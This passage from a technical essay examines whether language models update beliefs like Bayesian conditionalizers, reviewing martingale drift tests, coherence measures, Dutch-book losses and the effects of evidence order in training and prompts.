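where θ̂ is the parameter that best fits one continuation. For a coin, this is the continuation's share of heads. If m grows in proportion to n, a Bayesian's T₃ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many flips should halve it.

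Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian 300 times to see how much T₁ and T₂ vary by chance. The choice of prior hardly affected the resulting range. In one setting, replacing a uniform prior with one that strongly favoured tails moved the range by about 0.0001.

They told the models that the observations were independent and came from one source, such as a coin with an unknown bias. They also kept most continuations short, because a model with a 1 percent chance of losing track of the task at each step would do so at least once in 63 percent of 100-step continuations.

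### Results from GPT-3 to GPT-4

The models in these tests date from 2020 to 2023, so the results may not hold for current ones. In the main coin experiment, the models read 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. When they generated 25 more flips, most stayed within the Bayesian range. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed for biases of 0.3 and 0.5, and the smallest GPT-3 model also did badly. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100 flips instead of 25. In another test, Llama 2 and Mistral, with 7 billion weights each, read 100 flips and generated 1,000. Their continuations drifted steadily towards heads.

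In the Gaussian experiment, the models read 100 numbers with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, then generated 50 more. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. When the mean was 0, the models often passed on short continuations. GPT-3.5's success at −1 was limited, because its forecasts were stable but too narrow. Its numbers had a variance of only 0.71, but the prompt gave the variance as 1, and a Bayesian's continuations would vary slightly more than that because the mean is uncertain.

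The clinical experiment used text records of imaginary patients, half of whom had a fever. The disease affected 70 percent of patients with a fever and 30 percent of the others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read 80 records and generated 40 (the paper's appendix gives 100 and 50), and the results for both models fell outside the Bayesian range.

Falck and colleagues measured how uncertainty scales with the number of flips, using a fair coin and short continuations, a setting where most models had passed the other checks. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips, while its spread was too large after many. A strong prior near the true bias could explain the overconfidence but not the large spread, because it would make the spread too small after many flips as well. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the Bayesian rate, though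 neither matched it exactly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only models in the study trained to follow instructions. The log-loss argument for Bayesian behaviour applies to next-token prediction, so later training of a different kind might well move a model further from Bayesian behaviour. But this comparison is only suggestive, because the models may differ in other ways.

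Falck and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-3 model on 10,000 sequences of flips from coins with uniformly distributed biases, much like the training in the earlier argument about millions of coins. The fine-tuned model passed more of the checks than before, but not all.

### How a small bias becomes a drift

A forecasting error too small to notice in any one forecast can still cause a large drift. Suppose a learner always adds 0.05 to the forecast of the coin learner from the opening section. After 25 heads in 50 flips, it forecasts heads with probability 0.55 instead of 0.50. It then generates slightly too many heads, counts them as evidence, and raises its forecast further. On average, each generated flip raises the forecast by 0.05 divided by the number of flips so far plus two. The total rise averages about 0.02 after 25 generated flips and 0.05 after 100. If the learner started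 from 100 flips and generated 1,000, the rise would average about 0.12.

The test also becomes more sensitive as the continuations get longer. With 200 continuations of a fair coin, chance alone gives T₁ a 95 percent range of about ±0.027 when each has 25 flips, and ±0.014 when each has 100. The biased learner's T₁ would be about −0.010 in the first case and −0.025 in the second, so it would usually pass the short test and fail the long one, although its flaw is the same in both. The short coin runs are therefore weak evidence that the models met the c.i.d. condition, and the later failures could come from a fault that was also present in the short runs.

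### What a failure rules out

A failed test shows that the model is not treating the data as exchangeable, although the prompt described them as independent draws from one source. But a model with fixed weights always conditions its own distribution over texts, by the chain rule. Falck and colleagues therefore claim too much about conditioning in general when they conclude that a model that fails does not follow "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning".

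The same rule explains why the test has to use the c.i.d. condition instead of the martingale property for a fixed event. A frozen model's implicit probability of heads on flip 150 is the average of its forecasts for that flip over all its own continuations. That average can't drift, so no frozen model could fail a test of the martingale property. The c.i.d. test detects a difference between the model's implicit probability of heads on flip 150 and its probability of heads on flip 51.

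A model could fail in this way by conditioning correctly on an unsuitable distribution. For example, if people made up many of the coin-flip lists in its training data and avoided long runs of heads, the model might accurately predict what such lists look like, and its forecasts would not be exchangeable. A failure is therefore strong evidence that the model's distribution doesn't suit the data, but only weak evidence about whether the model conditions. The test also does not measure the credences the model would state in words.

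Passing T₁ and T₂ doesn't show that a model is exchangeable either. One counterexample is the earlier learner with a constant step size, which moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. If its forecast is 0.6, a head raises it to 0.64 and a tail lowers it to 0.54. Weighted by its own probabilities, these average to 0.6, so its sequence is c.i.d. and both statistics are zero on average. But its forecast depends on the order of the outcomes. If it starts at 0.5, it forecasts heads with probability 0.55 after seven heads and then three tails, and 0.70 after three tails and then seven heads. The Bayesian forecast is 0.67 in either order.

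This learner would fail T₃. It always gives the latest flip a tenth of the weight, so its uncertainty about the coin never shrinks. A learner that passes all three checks is therefore a much better candidate for being Bayesian than one that passes only the first two, but we would still need to test how it responds to shuffled data.

### Are the models Bayesian on average?

Transformers need positional encodings, which mark each token's position in the sequence, to fully distinguish different word orders. In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025) attribute the failed tests to these encodings. They argue that a model's forecast depends on the order of the examples, but its performance is close to Bayesian when averaged over all orders.

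Their explanation relies on the false lemma that a forecaster has the martingale property if and only if reordering past data leaves its forecast unchanged. The learner that always adds 0.05 is a counterexample to one direction, because it drifts even though it uses only the counts of heads and tails, which reordering doesn't change. The learner that moves a tenth of the way is a counterexample to the other, because it depends on order but doesn't drift. Removing the positional encodings could therefore remove a model's order effects without removing its drift.

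In their tests of drift, Falck and colleagues shuffled the real observations before every continuation, so the drift they found is already an average over many orders of those observations. They did not shuffle the generated observations, so their result doesn't rule out every version of the averaging claim.

The measurement is also a problem. Chlon and colleagues write the martingale property as a requirement that the forecast stay the same when a new observation arrives, without averaging over what that observation might be. Any forecaster that learns from data violates this requirement. To measure the violation in GPT-3, they recorded the absolute change in the log probability of one flip when the preceding flip was also in the model's context. For sequences of ten flips with five heads, an exact Bayesian with a uniform prior would score about 0.11, while the curve they fitted to GPT-3's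 results, after removing periodic patterns, gives about 0.04 at that length. The measure evidently reflects how much a forecaster learns from a flip, not whether it learns coherently.

The paper's central equation has a similar problem. In it, the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them, increases when their ordering is given. But extra information cannot lengthen that program by more than a small constant. The equation adds the information that the ordering gives about the data when it should subtract it.

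The paper's experiments give only weak support to its claim. Averaging forecasts over k random orders reduced their standard deviation roughly in proportion to 1/√k, but this happens when averaging almost any independent measurements. GPT-3 also came within 1 percent of the best possible log loss after 20 coin flips, which is a good result, but small errors in probability barely increase log loss. On a fair coin, a forecaster that always gives heads a probability of 0.55 is also within 1 percent of the best possible loss. This insensitivity, not positional encodings, explains why a model can predict well and still fail a martingale test.

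A later version of the paper concedes that failed tests rule out exact prediction from an exchangeable posterior, and argues only that the resulting increase in log loss is small. It also presents the effect of positional encodings as an illustration instead of a theorem about transformers. These claims are much easier to defend. The new version proves that averaging a model's forecasts over different orderings of the same input gives an expected log loss no higher than the average loss of the separate forecasts. On a set of questions about supplied evidence, averaging reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and by 0.010 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. However, the theorem holds for any order-sensitive forecaster, Bayesian or not.

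Chlon and colleagues also compared the same Qwen model with an exact Bayesian linear regression. The model read pairs of digits, in which the second depended noisily on the first, and forecast the second digit of the next pair. The correlation between the model's expected value and the regression's was 0.935 with 25 pairs and 0.988 with 100. The full forecasts also became more alike, with the KL divergence falling from 0.388 to 0.131 bits. Any good regression method would approach the Bayesian answer as data accumulated, so this close agreement doesn't show which method the model used. The agreement also disappeared when the experimenters changed the format, asking whether the next number would exceed a threshold and reading off the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

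### Drift when a model repeats its answer

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions, which are closer to ordinary use than continuing a list of coin flips. They asked a model to answer one question many times in a row, with each answer on a new line and all the earlier ones in view. The model learns nothing new about the question from its own answers, so its average forecast should not change.

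In one example, Llama-3.1-8B's answer probabilities shifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues compare this shift to the early samples that users of a sampling algorithm discard, and suggest that the model has a coherent belief but can't express it immediately.

Two remedies each reduced the drift in Llama and in OLMo-3-7B, and combining them worked best. The first asks the question in the usual way several times and puts those "seed" answers into the prompt before the repeated ones. The second fine-tunes the model to make its early forecasts match its own later ones. The training loss compares the forecasts at two steps, averaged over several continuations, and adjusts only the earlier one. The fine-tuning used questions from only one of the three test sets, CommonsenseQA, but it reduced drift on all three.

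The table gives Llama's accuracy, followed by its calibration error, on general knowledge (TinyMMLU), science (AI2-ARC) and common sense (CommonsenseQA).

| Method | General knowledge | Science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 61.2%, 24.6% | 80.5%, 12.5% | 78.0%, 10.7% |
| Repeated answers | 46.0%, 17.6% | 62.6%, 16.2% | 50.0%, 12.7% |
| Repeated answers after five seeds | 61.2%, 12.8% | 80.7%, 12.6% | 78.0%, 19.7% |
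| Fine-tuned, with five seeds | 62.2%, 15.7% | 80.5%, 8.5% | 77.0%, 6.7% |

Without seeds, repeated answers were between 15 and 28 percentage points less accurate than direct ones, which makes it hard to regard the settled forecast as the model's true belief. The forecast may settle simply because the model copies its earlier answers. Suppose each new answer copies a randomly chosen earlier one. If the first five are B, B, C, B and D, the model gives B a probability of 0.6, and the expected value of that probability stays at 0.6 from then on. Copying therefore satisfies the martingale property whatever the first answers were.

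Copying would also explain why seeds restore accuracy. Seeds come from the model's direct answers, so a model that copied them would on average reproduce the direct forecast. This is consistent with the accuracies in the first and third rows, which are almost identical. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they suggest that the model's earlier answers summarize its uncertainty.

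Fine-tuning has the same ambiguity. A model can minimize the loss by ignoring its earlier answers. This is sensible when those answers contain no information, but it doesn't show that the model would respond correctly to real evidence. Calibration improved in most comparisons with direct answers, but seeding alone made it worse on the common-sense questions. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the martingale property as necessary but not sufficient for valid Bayesian inference.

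### What an incoherent update can cost

Falck and colleagues' statistics apply to streams of similar observations. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the test to any procedure that makes forecasts and updates them. The experimenter chooses a target to predict and an update design, which specifies what the model will observe next and in what order. The procedure is coherent for that target and design if updating on observations drawn from its own forecasts leaves its forecast of the target unchanged on average. It could still be incoherent for a different target or order. The definition also covers models that retrain on new data, like the neural networks in the earlier test of self-consistency.

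Reason and colleagues measure a failure by dividing the squared size of the average shift by the variance of the updates around that average. This incoherence ratio is 0 for a coherent procedure and 1 when the systematic and variable parts of an update are equally large. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the learner that always adds 0.05 has a ratio of about 0.012 for a single generated flip, so its drift is a small part of a typical update.

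They also calculate how much a bookmaker could take from an incoherent agent. Suppose an agent's credence in heads is 0.75, but after an update it will be either 0.7 or 0.3, which the agent considers equally likely, so the average later credence is 0.5. The agent starts with wealth of 1 and accepts any trade that seems fair to it at the time.

| Transaction | Change | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
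| Agent buys a ticket that pays 0.80 if heads | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| Agent sells a contract that pays 0.80 times its later credence in heads | +0.40 | 0.80 |
| After the update, agent pays out on the contract | −0.56 or −0.24 | 0.24 or 0.56 |
| Agent sells an identical ticket at its new price | +0.56 or +0.24 | 0.80 |

The payouts on the two tickets cancel out, so the agent loses 0.20 whatever happens. A rule limits the size of the bets by requiring that the agent's wealth always cover the largest possible payout on what it has sold, without counting anything it holds. After the last trade the agent has 0.80, exactly what it must pay on the ticket it sold if the coin lands heads.

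In general, let D be the total variation distance between the present forecast and the average later one, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Here D is 0.25. If each ticket pays s, the agent loses sD, and the rule requires 1 − sD to be at least s. The largest permitted s is therefore 1/(1 + D), and the sure loss is

D/(1 + D).

No other set of bets guarantees a larger loss. Every trade is fair at the agent's own prices, so a sure loss L can be at most D times the range of payoffs from the bets the agent made before the update. The rule limits that range to 1 − L, so L ≤ D(1 − L), which gives the same fraction, D/(1 + D), as the upper limit on L. Even an agent that is certain of heads now and will certainly switch to tails loses only half its wealth.

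The learner that always adds 0.05 would have a D of about 0.05 after 50 real flips and 100 generated ones, and could lose about 5 percent of its wealth. The bookmaker has to know the update rule in advance, which seriously limited the Dutch book argument for people. This matters less for software, since a bookmaker could run a copy. But the loss assumes that the learner's forecast for the next flip is also its price for a later flip. A frozen language model's implicit price for the later flip already includes the drift, so only someone who treats the flips as interchangeable, as coin flips are, would lose money this way.

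### Which models are coherent?

Reason and colleagues also designed a statistical test based on betting. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, at each simulated update, that the forecast will shift in the same direction as before. If the model is coherent, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20, so reaching it counts as evidence of incoherence. The experimenter can stop at any time without invalidating the result.

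Their main experiments include no large language model. They began with Gaussian processes, whose updates they could calculate exactly, and with sparse approximations that summarize the data with a limited number of points. They gave each model 24 observations and then 8 simulated ones. The test never rejected the exact method, and the approximations became more coherent as they used more summary points. Two versions made identical forecasts before the update, but only one allowed new summary points during it. That version was less coherent when it had few points, yet it was no less accurate after the update.

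They then tested many kinds of model on eight tables of real data. Whether a method had Bayesian origins was a poor predictor of its coherence. BART, a Bayesian method that averages many decision trees, had a median ratio of 0.71, because its posterior sampling algorithm explores the possibilities poorly in each run. CatBoost, a tree method without Bayesian origins, had a comparable median of 0.90 on the regression tasks. Ordinary logistic regression, which keeps a single estimate of its weights, had a median below 0.01.

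Accuracy was an equally poor guide to coherence. Some version of TabPFN, the transformer for small tables, had the best log loss on seven of the eight datasets. But on every classification task, TabPFN's ratio was at least ten times that of a Laplace approximation, which was nearly coherent but usually less accurate.

Incoherence does the most damage when a model plans around its own future updates. In one experiment, a model chose which data points to acquire to improve its later predictions. Several formulas for the value of a new point give the same answer for a conditionalizer. One subtracts the expected uncertainty after the update from the present uncertainty. Another subtracts it from the uncertainty of the average later forecast. With a variational model that ignored correlations between weights, selecting points with the first formula was worse than selecting them at random. Using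 the second formula with the same model came within 0.008 nats of exact Bayesian inference.

In a larger experiment with eight approximate models and 1,000 simulated tasks, the two formulas chose different data in 26 to 80 percent of decisions, depending on the model. Models with higher incoherence ratios generally had more distorted estimates of the value of new data. However, the loss from a wrong choice depended on the model's accuracy and was unrelated to the ratio. For example, two models with about the same ratio lost 0.030 and 0.0035 nats per disagreement. A failed martingale test is therefore a good reason to check a model's decisions, but it doesn't measure how bad they are.

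### Why one record of forecasts is not enough

All of these tests depend on repeating an update many times from the same starting point. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2024) shows why a single run is not enough. Vovk considers any finite sequence of outcomes and any sequence of forecasts in which no forecast gives a possible future zero probability. He proves that some larger probability distribution could have produced this exact record, and that under this distribution every forecast is the correct conditional probability given the outcomes so far and some further information.

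In the coin example, a forecaster sees a tail after 7 heads in 10 flips, then gives heads a probability of 0.99. Conditionalizing on the tail alone would give 0.615. But the forecaster might also have received a private signal with two equally likely values, one justifying a credence of 0.99 and the other 0.24. These average to 0.615, so the jump is consistent with conditioning on both the tail and the signal. The signal is the hidden evidence in Huttegger's theorem, and we can't tell from a single record what credence its other value would have produced.

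The excuse is often fair for people. Vovk gives the example of a weather forecaster, whose forecast for tomorrow depends on reports from stations around the world as well as on whether it rained today. The excuse doesn't apply to the models that Falck and colleagues tested. A frozen model receives only its prompt, and the experimenters could restart it 200 times to see how its forecasts changed on average.

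A single record can still count against a forecaster. Vovk describes a sceptic who starts with a small sum, buys tickets on future events at the forecaster's prices, and sells them at the new prices the next day. The sceptic's wealth may never fall below zero. If the forecasts were correct conditional probabilities, the sceptic would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of multiplying the initial sum by 20, even if the forecaster had private information. A gain that large is strong evidence that something is wrong, but the cause could be inaccurate forecasts or incoherent updates. When there is no private information, Vovk separates these causes by splitting the gain into a part that comes from the outcomes and a part that comes from differences between each new forecast and the one that conditioning the previous forecast would have produced.

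## Does the order of the evidence change what is learned?

A conditionalizer ends up with the same credences whether it learns E and then F or F and then E, because either way it has conditioned on "E and F". This is true for any prior, provided that the order of arrival isn't itself evidence. For example, a detective who finds a footprint and a receipt should reach the same conclusion whichever she finds first.

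Reordering a list can change the evidence itself. In a bare list of daily temperatures, position is the only record of the date, so 10, 20, 30 suggests a warming trend and 20, 30, 10 does not. If each temperature is labeled with its day, reordering the list leaves the evidence unchanged. With exchangeable data, such as coin flips, position carries no information even without labels.

Order can also matter only in part, as in the Markov exchangeable data that Aswadi and colleagues discuss. The probability of such data depends only on the first item and on how many times each kind of transition from one item to the next occurs. If daily weather is like this, sun-sun-rain-sun is as probable as sun-rain-sun-sun, because both start with sun and contain the same three transitions. Sun-sun-sun-rain has just as many sunny days, but its probability may differ because its transitions are different.

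In a conversation, order usually matters a great deal, because the meaning of a reply like "no" depends on the question before it. Order also matters when a source chooses what to show first. Suppose someone flips a coin twice and always reports a head first if there is one. If the first report is a tail, the other flip must have landed tails too. If the reports came in random order and the first was a tail, the coin learner with a uniform prior would give the other flip a 1/3 chance of heads.

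### Two flips in either order

The result of gradient descent depends on the order of the evidence, whether or not that order is informative. Suppose a learner starts with a forecast of 0.5 for heads and moves it halfway towards each outcome. A head raises the forecast to 0.75, and a tail then lowers it to 0.375. A tail followed by a head gives 0.25 and then 0.625. The Bayesian forecast moves 1/3 of the way towards the first outcome and 1/4 of the way towards the second, so it ends at 0.5 in either order.

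The same calculation works approximately for a network. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the loss on two batches of data at the starting weights θ, and let H₁ and H₂ be the Hessians, the matrices that describe how each loss curves there. With step size η, training on batch 1 moves the weights to θ − ηg₁. The gradient for batch 2 at that point is about g₂ − ηH₂g₁, since a move changes a gradient by the curvature times the distance moved. The weights after both steps are therefore

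θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁ if batch 1 comes first, and

θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₁g₂ if batch 2 comes first.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the effect of the order:

η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂).

For the coin with squared error, both Hessians are 1, and the gradients are −0.5 for the head and 0.5 for the tail. The formula gives 0.25 × (−0.5 − 0.5) = −0.25, which is exactly 0.375 − 0.625. For a network, the formula omits terms in η³ and above. The difference vanishes if each batch's gradient points only in directions where the other batch's loss is flat, so order doesn't matter when the two batches' losses depend on separate weights.

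Halving the step size cuts this difference to a quarter, but the learner learns half as much from each batch. It needs more steps to learn as much as before, and the arrangement of those steps then affects the result. The table shows the coin learner's final forecast under several schedules. The Bayesian forecast is 0.5 in every case.

| Schedule | Heads first | Tails first |
|---|---|---|
| One head and one tail, step size 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
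| Five alternating pairs, step size 0.1 | 0.483 | 0.517 |
| Five of one, then five of the other, step size 0.1 | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| Many alternating pairs, step size 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

Small steps nearly remove the effect when heads and tails alternate, but when they come in blocks, splitting the same amount of training into ever smaller steps never brings the gap below 0.155. Repeating the passes without changing the order or the step size doesn't help either. The forecast settles into a cycle, and the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.33.

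Shuffling makes the average over many runs equal to 0.5 in this example, although any single run still ends on one side or the other. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) derives the same interaction between gradients and Hessians, credits earlier work on optimization, and compares the interaction to interference between waves. Under random shuffling, the effects of successive steps point in different directions, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, the total is 100 times the effect of one step. It would be 10,000 times that effect if they all pointed the same way, because the total would then grow in proportion to the number of steps.

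Averaging over the two orders cancels only the difference between them, so LeDoux's claim that the interaction itself averages towards zero under shuffling is too strong. The average of the two results above still contains η²(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂)/2, which is zero for one head and one tail but not in general. The average therefore need not equal the weights from one step on both batches together.

LeDoux also shows how large the effect can be, by training a small transformer to add numbers modulo 9,973 from 0.3 percent of the possible sums. When the examples were reshuffled for every pass, the network got 0.30 percent of unseen sums right after 5,000 passes. When they came in the same order on every pass, it reached 99.5 percent after 487 passes with one order and 659 with another. One of these orders was a random shuffle, and the other grouped the sums by a property of one of the numbers to be added.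 Neither order contained any evidence about the answers, so a conditionalizer would have ignored both. Departing from conditionalization helped greatly here, but the benefit may depend on the shortage of data. In a smaller problem with 26.5 percent of the sums, the network learned under all three arrangements, and a fixed order made it only about 20 percent faster.

### Training order in language models

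Fine-tuning on one kind of example and then another resembles the blocks in the table. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on two kinds of question about neuroscience papers and tested them on a third. They varied the order of the first two kinds but kept the examples and the number of steps the same. In one comparison, the models learned to write definitions and to criticize research methods, and the test questions required combining two pieces of evidence. Models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights were 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate when the definitions came last.

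These runs gradually reduced the learning rate, so the last block of examples got smaller updates. With a constant rate, the 4-billion-weight model's gap grew from 9.6 to 15.1 points, which is what we would expect if later examples counted for more.

But recency doesn't explain the other results. Siboni and Rostami predicted that a model would do better when the more helpful kind of example came last. Of the four other pairs in their main test, three showed no clear difference and one showed a 5.5-point difference contrary to their prediction. With three runs per order, they could reliably detect only effects of about 2 points or more. The second-order formula makes these mixed results less surprising, because the effect depends on how each batch's gradient interacts with the other's curvature, which can favour either order.

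Even an ordinary shuffle can affect what a model learns when there are few examples. Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, drew ten small sets of sentence pairs and trained a model on ten different shuffles of each. They attribute 53 to 90 percent of the variance in translation scores to order with 100 pairs, and 65 to 94 percent with 500. In one run with a batch size of one, the Filipino word for "prayer" appeared at step 91, and the model later misused it in 253 of 1,012 test sentences. In another shuffle, the word appeared at step 14 and the model did not make this mistake.

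Each set's average score comes from only ten runs, so the averages would differ by chance even if all the sets were equally good. The calculated share of the variance due to order would then be only about 91 percent. The highest percentages therefore suggest that the choice of sentences made almost no difference, but order can account for a large share of the variance without changing the scores much.

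The effects of order seem narrower in pretraining. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared several orders for models with 14 to 410 million weights. One order improved accuracy on a type of question grammar by about 9 points on average, with the largest gains in the smallest models and none in the largest. The differences were mostly in a few such skills, with no general improvement.

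Order can also affect a network's activations in ways that no test of accuracy would reveal. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages on facts about 16,000 people, replacing each name with a made-up one. They then asked the model about these people and averaged its activations for each stage. The six averages lay in the order of training along one direction in activation space. Linear probes could distinguish people in the first stage from those in the last with about 90 percent accuracy, even for people the probes had not been trained on.

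When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one stage's facts again, that stage moved to the "most recent" end of this direction, so the direction does not record when the model was first trained on a fact. But after 30 passes through all the facts shuffled together, the probes could still distinguish first-stage facts from last-stage facts with about 63 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. All the facts were equally recent by then, so the direction can't be a simple measure of recency.

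A Bayesian learner could remember when it learned something, so this trace of training order is not a failure to conditionalize. It might be useful if a later text corrected an earlier one. After extra fine-tuning, the model could use the trace to name the right training stage for unfamiliar people about 80 percent of the time. But in ordinary training the order of texts mostly comes from a developer's shuffle, so a model that gave more weight to recently trained facts would be treating an arbitrary order as evidence.

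Measuring order effects by retraining is expensive, since even ten batches have 3,628,800 possible orders. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, train a model once, save its weights after every batch, and compute the update that each batch would cause at each saved point. To estimate the result of a new order, they take the stored update for the right batch and correct it for the distance between the saved weights and the new ones:

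new update ≈ stored update + (new weights − saved weights) × slope of the update.

This method extends the two-batch calculation to a whole training run with the Adam optimizer. For ten batches, it needs 100 updates, one for each combination of batch and saved point. Each retraining needs ten, so the method saves work only when comparing more than about ten orders. Yang and colleagues use it to search for good orders and to study how a batch's position affects how well the model remembers it. The correction is local, so it should become less reliable as the new weights move away from the saved ones. Su and Zhang tried and failed to predict forgetting from small weight changes, which is a reason for caution.

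### The order of a prompt

In-context learning involves no gradient steps, but the order of the examples in a prompt still strongly affects it, as Lu and colleagues found in 2022 (cited by Flores and colleagues). *OptiSeq* (2025) tested all six orders of three examples and found that accuracy varied by about 12 percentage points when models wrote sequences of software commands and by about 17 points when they classified texts.

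Other tests have found much smaller order effects. In the text classification and regression tasks of *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), the standard deviation of the loss across orders was only about 11 percent of its average. Chlon and colleagues gave a 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model 1,200 general knowledge questions, each with eight examples in 16 random orders. Averaging the forecasts over the orders lowered the loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212. This small gain implies that the probability of the right answer typically varied by about 7 percent of its value across orders.

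Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, compared language models to a Gaussian process with fixed settings, a Bayesian method that conditions exactly on the points it has seen. They gave both the same sequences of points on an unknown curve, one point at a time, and asked for predictions elsewhere on the curve. The same points came in random order, with the most informative first, or with the least informative first.

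The Gaussian process grew steadily more confident and reached the same final state regardless of the order of the data. The language models' confidence fell at first and then recovered, reaching its low point earlier when the informative data points came first. Their final predictions could also differ between orders.

A Bayesian can become less certain after seeing new evidence. Someone who is 90 percent sure that a curve is a straight line, and then sees a point that is nine times as likely under the alternative, drops to 50 percent. So the temporary loss of confidence need not be a sign of belief revision inside the model, though Lei and Cooper treat it as one since new points can only rule curves out. The Gaussian process can't become less certain because its uncertainty depends only on where the points are, not on their values. The different final states are better evidence against conditionalization,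 at least if the order of the points was uninformative.

Newer models that reason before they answer show much smaller average effects. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models ten experimental results and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. One result strongly supported the hypothesis, and they placed it first, fourth, seventh or tenth among the same neutral results. The table shows, in decibans, how the odds changed when that result moved from the later places to first place. An increase of ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten. The last column applies the average shift to a credence of 0.5.

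| Model | Average shift in decibans (95% interval) | A credence of 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +0.69 (0.21 to 1.18) | 0.54 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 (0.11 to 0.30) | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −0.03 (−0.29 to 0.23) | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 (−0.37 to −0.18) | 0.48 |

The average shift can be near zero even when individual cases shift a lot in both directions. With 768 cases, the width of GPT-5.6-Sol's interval implies that its shift in individual cases had a standard deviation of about 3.7 decibans, enough to turn a credence of 0.5 into 0.70. Some of this variation is probably randomness in the model's answers that would appear even if the order stayed the same. The result shows that GPT-5.6-Sol has no general preference for early evidence, but its credence in any one case may still depend on order.

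Long lists are much harder. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 models lists of 2,000 short items, such as film reviews, and asked whether most were, for example, positive or negative. The majority always made up 55 percent of the list. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst of seven arrangements, and the gap was about 90 points for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. Models generally did best when all the majority items came first, and over half did worst when these items were in the middle. Order still affected accuracy in lists of only 100 items.

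Chen and colleagues found a likely cause in the models' written reasoning. In 72 percent of the 222 traces they read that led to wrong answers, the model mainly discussed items from the start of the list, typically stopping within the first 200. This shortcut is reasonable for a shuffled list, where the majority among the first 200 items would match the overall majority about 92 percent of the time, but it fails badly on a sorted one. In these cases the model seems to treat the order as random and ignore most of the evidence.

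### Could the model be right to use order?

A defender of Bayesian in-context learning can reply that natural text is not exchangeable. News reports put the main point first, and later statements in a long exchange of messages often correct earlier ones. A model that has learned these patterns would conditionalize correctly and still give different answers to differently ordered prompts. This may well explain some of the results above. In Lei and Cooper's test, for example, a model could reasonably assign some probability to the hypothesis that whoever chose the points had a reason for showing them in that order.

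Models can also learn when to ignore order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, then shuffled the earlier trials in the prompt 50 times. Shuffling hardly changed the predictions in a task where people made separate judgements of similarity, but it did change them, as it should, in a task where each offer depended on the person's previous answer. A model that ignored all the earlier trials would produce the first result but not the second.

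Telling the model that the order is random is the most direct way to rule out the reply. Falck and colleagues came closest to doing this, because the prompts in their martingale tests described the observations as independent draws from one source. But those tests measured drift as the models generated new data, not how much reshuffling the same data changed a forecast.

The prompt experiments in this section do not include such an instruction by design, but some rule out the reply in other ways. In Chen and colleagues' test, the answer is the majority label in a list, which does not depend on the order of the items, whatever habits writers have. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) gave models an image and a conflicting description in either order. Telling them to trust the image if the two conflicted should have made the order irrelevant, but the order effect was still between 89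 and 145 percent of its original size. In a similar test with speech and text, the order effect rose from 22.5 to 34.6 percentage points as the instructions to trust the speech became stronger.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) changed the prompt without adding any evidence. In two models with 27 billion weights, reversing the order of the text changed judgements by 41.8 and 26.7 percentage points. Adding irrelevant structure to the prompt reduced these effects to 16.0 and 11.7 points. If the models had been drawing a sensible inference from the order, irrelevant structure should not have reduced the effects by more than half.

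The reply also implies that models trained on similar text should mostly agree about which orders are informative. *OptiSeq* found that an order that worked well for one model could work badly for another, and that the best order changed from one question to the next. Some of that variation could reflect real differences in training data, but it is hard to see what writing convention would make the order of three news articles informative in different ways for Llama 3 and an IBM Granite model.

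## Does fine-tuning on a fact give the beliefs that conditioning on it would give?

A developer can add a fact to a language model by training it on a text, and a user can add the same fact by putting the text in the prompt. This allows a direct test of conditionalization. If A is a claim and E is the text, a model that conditionalizes on its own prior during training should satisfy

P_trained(A) = P_original(A given E),

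where the right-hand side is the original model's credence in A when E is in its prompt. The test doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and it is hard to say what probability each option deserves. Here it is enough for the trained model to divide its credence in the same way as the original model does after reading the sentence.

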